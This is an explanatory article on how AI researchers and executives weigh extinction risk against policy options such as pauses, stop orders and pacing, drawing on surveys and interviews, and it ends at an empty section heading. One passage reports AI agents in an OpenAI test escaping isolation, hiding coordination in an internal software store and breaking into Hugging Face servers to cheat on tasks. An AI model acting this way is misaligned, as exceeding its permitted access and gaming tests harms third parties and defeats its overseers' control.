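# Political action on existential risk among AI developers and researchers: beliefs, motivations and advocacy

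## Belief in extinction risk and the forms of political action

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Many people who build or study AI take this risk seriously, including the heads of several leading AI companies. Since 2023, some have signed public statements about it, lobbied legislators or left their jobs. Others who take the risk seriously oppose most government limits on AI, or would accept limits only if every serious competitor did too.

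Extinction gets more attention, but the definition of existential risk also covers a world in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems make the important decisions and people can never regain control of those decisions.

People in the field often state their belief as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The two figures probably aren't comparable, since the future can go very badly without humanity going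 extinct. Neither man's figure comes with a statement of what he expects governments to do in the meantime, which is an important omission.

A few frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models of the day. Much of the worry inside them concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes the degrees of it. At one end, AI models do chores such as writing code to filter data, which companies have given them for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without any human intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

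### Interventions, from weakest to strongest

A political intervention is any use of public power to constrain AI developers, so voluntary commitments fall just below the scale. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared industry standards to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may get ahead of people. Under the proposal, progress would be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A company that breaks such a promise may lose some reputation and some staff, but no official can penalise it for the breach alone.

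A reporting duty requires a company to disclose information but does not otherwise restrict its choices. Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Members of Congress have circulated proposals for mandatory incident reporting but have not agreed on whether a federal law should bar states from making their own rules on the same matter (preemption).

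Mandatory audits go further, because government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would test the models rather than leaving this to the company. Amodei would add embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee and could check whether a company's safeguards operate as it describes them. Anthropic has already let some in voluntarily, but under a legal duty it could not remove them.

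To stop a model after an alarming audit, a government needs the power to issue a stop order, a legal order that halts the model's training or use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing and for a government able to block dangerous models. His November proposal explicitly covers training and use inside the company as well as commercial release. The "kill switch" that some lawmakers favour is milder than its name suggests. It would require certain companies to remain able to stop their own systems after a breach, but the companies would keep control of the switch.

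Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development across companies, including slowing it. A single country can attempt this by law. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. An international agreement would bind several countries to such limits at once, which makes it stronger but much harder to reach. Companies could also agree among themselves to pace development. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked for this on 4 September 2026, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

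The strongest demand is a moratorium, a halt to a defined kind of AI development, either for a time or until certain conditions hold. Proposals vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months. The same institute's 2025 statement, signed by 134,015 people by the institute's count, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development so that Congress has time to write good law.

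This ordering ranks measures by how much force they apply to a company, which is a poor guide to how much they achieve. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have modelled some of the options. In their model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, delayed it by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the run-up. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks delayed it by two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These estimates come from one model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that a costly and visible measure can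 delay automation very little.

### What individuals can do

People who support or oppose any of these measures can sign a statement, lobby officials, donate, speak out, resign, strike or protest. These actions differ mainly in how much a person has to give up and in whether one person can do them alone.

Signing a statement takes little effort, and its influence depends on who else signs. Speaking out ranges from a social media post, such as the warning by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that people could lose control over superintelligence, to a chief executive's 4,000-word essay. Lobbying tends to favour those with access to legislators, as Amodei and OpenAI have. Both back three bills that would tighten controls on exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Donors can give to candidates, advocacy groups or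 a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. Such money can fund campaigns like Irreplaceable's, which opened with a seven-figure sum and was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

People who resign lose their salary and the influence that came with the job. A strike works only if enough people stop work together to hurt the employer. Anyone can protest, including people no AI company would employ. Unlike employees and outside protesters, chief executives can order their own company to slow down, and this political act is itself a measure to reduce the risk.

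None of these acts belongs to a particular rung of the scale. People have resigned over modest demands and signed very radical ones.

### From the pause letter to December 2026

The public argument took roughly its present shape in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that now has 31,810 signatories. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

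On 30 May, ten weeks after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a statement consisting of a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories held that the world should make it "a global priority" to keep AI from wiping out humanity, as it should with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among them, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might make it easier.

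It did make it easier, but the sentence proposes no specific measure. A person who wanted a worldwide ban could sign it, and so could a person who wanted more research funding and no new law. Within two weeks, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the scientists' warning in support of global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that he presented a view as uniform among experts when they were deeply divided, including on whether AI will transform society at all. The statement is good evidence that prominent people thought the risk worth taking seriously, but it shows almost nothing about what they wanted governments to do.

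For three years after that, the danger remained mostly a matter of argument and laboratory tests. Then, in July 2026, AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned an internal software store into a message board, found routes to the internet and began to share their discoveries. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on dozens of its servers, though none of this improved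 their test scores. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It fell far short of an existential catastrophe, and the agents' purpose, so far as anyone can tell, was to cheat on a test. But no human had directed the attack, and some agents had noted in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised. The politics were already shifting before it happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first from a frontier company, to 4 June. After July, events came quickly:

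- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research released a separate 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had requested and had confined to the days from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
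- September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, an event that Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits with putting AI safety in the spotlight. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company heads signed their accord with Trump.
- 30 November: Amodei published his proposals for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders published theirs for industry standards a few hours later. Democrats had by then won the midterm elections.
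- Early December: Irreplaceable launched its campaign, and Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

### Why belief does not settle the stance

It is tempting to read a person's politics off their p(doom), as though anyone who feared extinction enough would have to support a ban. The arithmetic does not work that way. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe without some measure and p1 the risk with it. Let q be the chance that a government enacts the measure and enforces it. Then the expected risk, for someone who holds these estimates, is

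q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0, which equals p0 − q × (p0 − p1).

The measure's expected benefit is therefore q × (p0 − p1), which a supporter has to weigh against its drawbacks. The level of fear, p0, affects this benefit only through the difference p0 − p1.

Two people who agree about the danger can expect opposite effects from the same law, as an invented example shows. Ines and Paul both work on AI, and both put the risk of extinction at 20% if nothing changes. A legislature is considering a law that would let the government halt dangerous training runs. Ines thinks the law would cut the risk to 10%. Paul thinks it would raise the risk to 22%, because only careful companies would obey it, while reckless ones would move abroad and pull ahead. Both give the law an even chance of passing. Their colleague Tom thinks the whole subject is overblown.

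| | Risk without the law (p0) | Risk with it (p1) | Expected risk if q = 50% | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5 points lower |
| Paul | 20% | 22% | 21% | 1 point higher |
| Tom | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points lower |

Paul should oppose the law even if it cost nothing. Tom, who is a tenth as worried as Paul, might well vote for it if he thought it would cost little. Greater fear would not make Ines and Paul agree either. Suppose the incident in July persuades both that the risk is 40%, and each still expects the law to change it by the same proportion. Ines now expects the law to lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and Paul expects it to raise the risk by 2. Both effects are twice as large as before, so each has twice as much reason to oppose the other.

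Paul and Ines might agree on the value of something higher up the scale. Suppose both think that a treaty binding every country would cut the original 20% risk to 8%, but has only a 5% chance of being adopted, which makes it worth 0.6 percentage points. Paul would prefer the treaty to a law he thinks does harm, while Ines would see it as a distraction from a law she thinks is worth 5 points.

Living under a measure may have drawbacks, such as later medical advances, but people bear these only if it passes. Campaigning for it takes effort whether or not it passes. The chance q scales the expected drawbacks of the measure in the same proportion as its expected benefit, so a small q is a reason to put one's effort elsewhere but no reason to think the law is bad. Someone who says that a moratorium "will never happen" is therefore arguing about whether to campaign for it, though people often mistake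 this for an argument about whether it would be a good law.

A published p(doom) also may not equal p0. A researcher who says 10% may be counting on governments to step in, and would say 30% if told that they never would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the choices of builders and governments change the size of the risk. If he is right, a p(doom) given without its assumptions about policy combines a view about the technology with a forecast about politics.

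The views of Amodei and Lifland are a real example of the same structure. Both take the danger seriously, and both support risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a claim about q, while "undesirable" is a claim about p1 and the downsides of a pause, since he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and does not want to forgo its benefits. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China's government were determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. They disagree greatly about what rivals would do and how many years of work safety requires.

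Axios describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all of them slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. A measure's p1 in the formula depends on whether it changes that situation or only handicaps the companies that comply.

A government that can halt any model can also abuse that power by using it against a company it dislikes or sparing one it favours. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still grant the government this power because he trusts the companies less.

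The q in the formula describes the measure, but a person deciding whether to sign or resign needs to know how much that one act would change q. Suppose Ines's resignation would raise q by a hundredth of a percentage point. By her estimates, that would lower the risk by one in 100,000, a change she would not notice in her own life. If the catastrophe is extinction, however, it would save 80,000 of eight billion lives in expectation. By Paul's estimates, her resignation would instead cause 16,000 deaths in expectation.

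## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers have often covered something close to p0, the risk if a given measure is not taken. They have sometimes covered how fast AI should advance, but hardly ever a particular law. Many researchers hold only one of these three views: that the risk is real, that it ranks above other problems, and that governments should act. Press reports tend to assume that a researcher who holds the first view also holds the other two.

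### Estimates of the risk

Most of the figures that journalists quote come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which has polled people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since the first round in 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

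In the first round of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines more capable than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong.

In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents answered a more direct question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

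AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (about 10%) replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Their median answer to the same question was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

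The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People probably answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% after a modest shift in opinion. The mean can also mislead, because a minority with very high estimates pulls it up. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is easier to interpret. About half of the researchers who replied think there is at least a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe.

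Wording can greatly affect the answers in these surveys. Respondents in the fourth round gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why this 56-year gap is so large, though they think the different definitions may explain part of it. Estimates of the probability of extinction may also depend on wording, so they deserve some suspicion too.

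Like many published p(doom) estimates, the answers to the extinction question also come without any stated assumption about policy. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares put the question to the audience but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The average answer before the talk was about 50%. This is weak evidence of how the wording affects answers, because the audience had come to hear Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was presumably more worried than most from the start. Asking the same sample of researchers the question with and without the assumption would be cheap, and would show how much government action they already assume in their published estimates.

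### Does familiarity explain concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why researchers' estimates differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

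Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature and four from ordinary machine learning. Two-thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but its detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

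Respondents then rated nine statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. Some of the statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research. Five of the nine bear most closely on political action:

| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
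| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

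The safety researchers' answers stand out, but the group was very small. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests seven respondents, and the industry averages suggest 14. Replacing a couple of respondents could have noticeably changed the averages in either column.

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. People who regard advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want more caution. Respondents who knew the safety literature better leaned towards the agent view. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

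Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with this research than to disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, and those who worry most may choose to work on them.

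The survey included an experiment that could have helped test the unfamiliarity explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Answers hardly changed afterwards, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether education changes minds, but the result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation.

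At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people had heard about the risk and how large they thought it was before the talk. This fits poorly with Field's explanation, although people who chose to spend an evening on the subject may differ from researchers in general.

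### Belief and priority

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

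*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger survey, in which a University College London team questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. In reply to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, concludes that the survey "suggests not".

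This conclusion goes too far, because an open question about someone's main concern yields only one answer, and a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about something that is already happening. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. A powerful AI with badly set goals, a standard existential risk scenario, came well down the list, but 46% still thought it deserved that level of concern.

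A similar gap appears among the general public. In an earlier survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The group then asked a new sample for their reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 31% in that sample who disagreed:

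- 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change.
- 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 22% said that AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% expected people to keep AI under control, and another 9% pointed to its benefits.

The most common objection was to ranking AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents objected to this comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others rejected the talk of extinction but still wanted people to monitor AI and use it carefully. One somewhat disagreed with the statement because AI need not lead to extinction as long as governments regulate it. This respondent disagreed with making the risk a priority but assumed that governments would act on it.

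Rethink Priorities concludes that some of those who disagreed might still support action to reduce the risk. It did not ask them about any particular measure, so its study shows that some people hold both views but not how common this is. The respondents were not AI researchers, but the same reasoning could apply to a researcher who declines to sign a statement on extinction. Counts of signatures, including counts by company, cannot reveal such reasoning.

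### How fast, and by whose decision

Researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey split almost evenly on which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace was the choice of 34%, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

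If about half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more and only a third want to slow down, quite a few must put the risk that high without wanting to slow down. They aren't necessarily inconsistent, since some may reason as Paul did in the invented example and others may think the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

Four in ten respondents to the London survey said that developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said that they should, according to Tech Brew (2025). These results sound more cautious than the other survey's, but someone content with the current pace could also reject building AI "as quickly as possible". The two surveys are compatible, and neither found a majority for slowing down.

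Field asked when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and the industry group was split. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. A person's preferred timing seems to depend partly on whether they think a misbehaving AI could be switched off, a question that experiments can help answer.

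In a newer but much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down the most advanced AI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. About 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This could be the same poll, with the "slow down" and "stop" responses combined.

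Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, chance could move a figure near 40% by nine or ten percentage points in either direction. The result is too imprecise to show that support for slowing has grown since the AI Impacts survey, in which 34% supported it in answer to a different question.

AI experts are more supportive when asked about regulation in general, even though many are optimistic about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters and AI experts both favoured regulating AI, although the voters considered large-scale risks more likely and more damaging. The experts' milder view of the risks fits with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

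However, "regulation" can mean anything from a duty to report incidents to a moratorium. As far as the published results show, none of these researchers was asked whether they would support a stop order, a 60-day waiting period or a treaty, or whether such a measure would reduce the risk. The surveys therefore provide very little evidence about p1, the risk with a measure in place. Legislators who cite them in favour of a bill are supplying their own estimate of p1.

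### Who answers, and when

About nine in ten of the people invited to the AI Impacts and Field surveys did not take part. Their views may differ from those of the people who answered, which could skew the results. One researcher who ignored an AI Impacts invitation suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those eager to be heard, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

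Nonresponse bias could be large. If researchers who ignored the fourth AI Impacts survey were half as likely as those who replied to put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%. There is no particular reason to assume that gap, and nonrespondents could instead be more likely to put the risk that high. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits that surveyors can look up in advance, but they cannot check in the same way whether response rates varied with people's estimates of the risk.

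Even with a perfect response rate, a survey can establish only what researchers believe. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis" before they answer. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method, and she may well be right about sampling. But forecasts of human extinction have no track record, so researchers' agreement, where they agree, is weak evidence about the size of the risk. It is much better evidence about the field's politics, because people act on what they believe.

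In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. In the 2023 round, that date moved to 2047. If opinion can shift that much in about a year, answers from 2024 are a poor guide to what researchers think at the end of 2026. The London survey and the fourth AI Impacts round both took place more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. Of the polls with a known date, only the one by Cybernews came after it.

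The most serious gap is that no representative survey appears to exist of staff at frontier companies, the people with the most influence over the outcome. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few of them, because it draws names from venues where their employers have published less and less. Other surveys also lean towards universities. According to The Decoder, academics made up 67% of the 475 respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. More than 1,200 employees signed the July 2026 letter on tools for slowing AI development, but that does not show what their colleagues thought.

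In 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more sceptical than frontier company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Surveys with many academics may therefore understate how seriously people inside the companies take recursive self-improvement. In Field's own survey, however, the 14 or so industry respondents were slightly more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though they may not have worked at frontier companies.

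## What interviews show about people's reasons

Surveys seldom include questions about why a researcher who puts the risk at 10% also thinks AI should not slow down. Since 2023 a few people have asked about this in interviews, mostly with small groups they could easily reach, so their findings show which reasons people give for which positions but not how common any reason is.

### Signing without agreeing

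Thousands of people signed the 2023 pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the paper for a course, and it had not been peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions in response to 143 emails and spoke with 21 signatories, mostly in late April and early May 2023.

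Almost none of the interviewed signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

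These signatories wanted the letter to draw attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. They all put q, the chance in the earlier formula that anyone would adopt and enforce the pause, close to zero, and signed in the hope of making some other outcome more likely.

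These answers may reflect hindsight. Most of the interviews took place at least four weeks after the letter came out, when it was already famous and a pause looked no closer. Someone who had half hoped for a pause in March might not have admitted or remembered it by late April. The interviewees also read and approved the way the paper presented them, so misquotation is unlikely, but they may have had embarrassing material removed. Interviews with signatories also can't show why other people refused to sign.

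A signature count looks like a poor measure of support for a pause. Rethink Priorities found people who rejected a statement on extinction risk but still wanted some action. Struckman and Kupiec found people who signed a call for a pause without expecting one, some of whom did not think a pause was the right step.

The signatories' proposals varied widely, though none would have left AI entirely to the market. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research company in Britain, wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise training data but did not want OpenAI or anyone else to stop. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. Vardi and two others raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher who worries most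 about extinction, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. His argument leaves out the benefits and depends on a ban working, and many people who put the risk well above 1% would dispute it on one of those grounds.

Some of these views have dated. Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would let a group of researchers get in their way. That was a fair assessment of a petition's chances, but by October 2026 some of the objectors were people the companies could hardly do without. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) describe a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies who challenge executives and shape policy. Any deal the companies make with Washington or with each other would also have to satisfy their top scientists. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged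 by how quickly the Biden administration was moving in 2023, but his optimism fits poorly with the largely voluntary accord of 2026.

### What safety specialists wanted from governments

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports 17 interviews that McLean held with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All the interviewees took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. McLean describes his approach as more qualitative than that of Vael Gates's AI Risk Discussions, a larger project that covered about 100 AI researchers. He chose people for their seniority, for variety of opinion and background, and because he could reach them. He approached the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation, but nobody there was available, so the interviews probably under-represent people who want a halt to AI development.

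McLean's counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. When he asked how the safety community might prevent a catastrophe, eight respondents stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, while two said they were not enthusiastic about regulation. The most common proposal was compulsory safety testing before release. A test might catch a dangerous model before it did any damage, and the discovery would alert everyone else to the problem. The campaigner Holly Elmore also wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down the data centres that a rogue model was using. She thought pressure from an informed public was the best way to get such laws, and accepted the risk that AI would become a partisan issue.

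Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good ways to align AI and thought researchers would need to try many approaches. But he conceded that regulation could backfire by slowing careful countries while reckless ones carried on. Paul, in the invented example, opposed the law for that reason. Cottier still favoured delay, presumably because he thought the effect was smaller or the extra time worth more. Knowing that someone has a particular worry about regulation is therefore not enough to tell whether they support it. David Krueger had a different worry, that people might break limits on AI as routinely as drivers break speed limits, since they would have strong incentives to use it for more and more.

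Respondents were much warmer towards slowing down than towards pausing. Three wanted to slow AI development in one way or another. Three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one was in favour of a pause. Alex Turner would have preferred a slower pace but saw the pause proposals as a panicked response to scenarios that he considered baseless. Nora Belrose had practical objections:

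- Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models.
- Progress might come in a sudden leap once the pause ended.
- Research would go underground, where the rules are looser.

Belrose also put the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%, compared with about 1% for an AI takeover, and she favoured open-source AI because it would spread power more widely. Someone with these estimates could reasonably oppose a licensing system that left AI in the hands of a few approved companies, even though someone more afraid of a takeover would welcome it.

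McLean also asked about the safety movement's mistakes. Nine respondents said the movement relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although each was founded partly out of concern about safety. Daniel Filan remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three respondents said the movement had long underrated the public and the law as routes to safety. Elmore suspected that people had preferred technical work partly because they enjoyed it.

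The proposals and campaigns of late 2026 mean that the complaint about neglecting the public and the law no longer fits. The complaint about the companies is probably more justified now, because the competition that respondents feared has intensified.

### Where opposing arguments part

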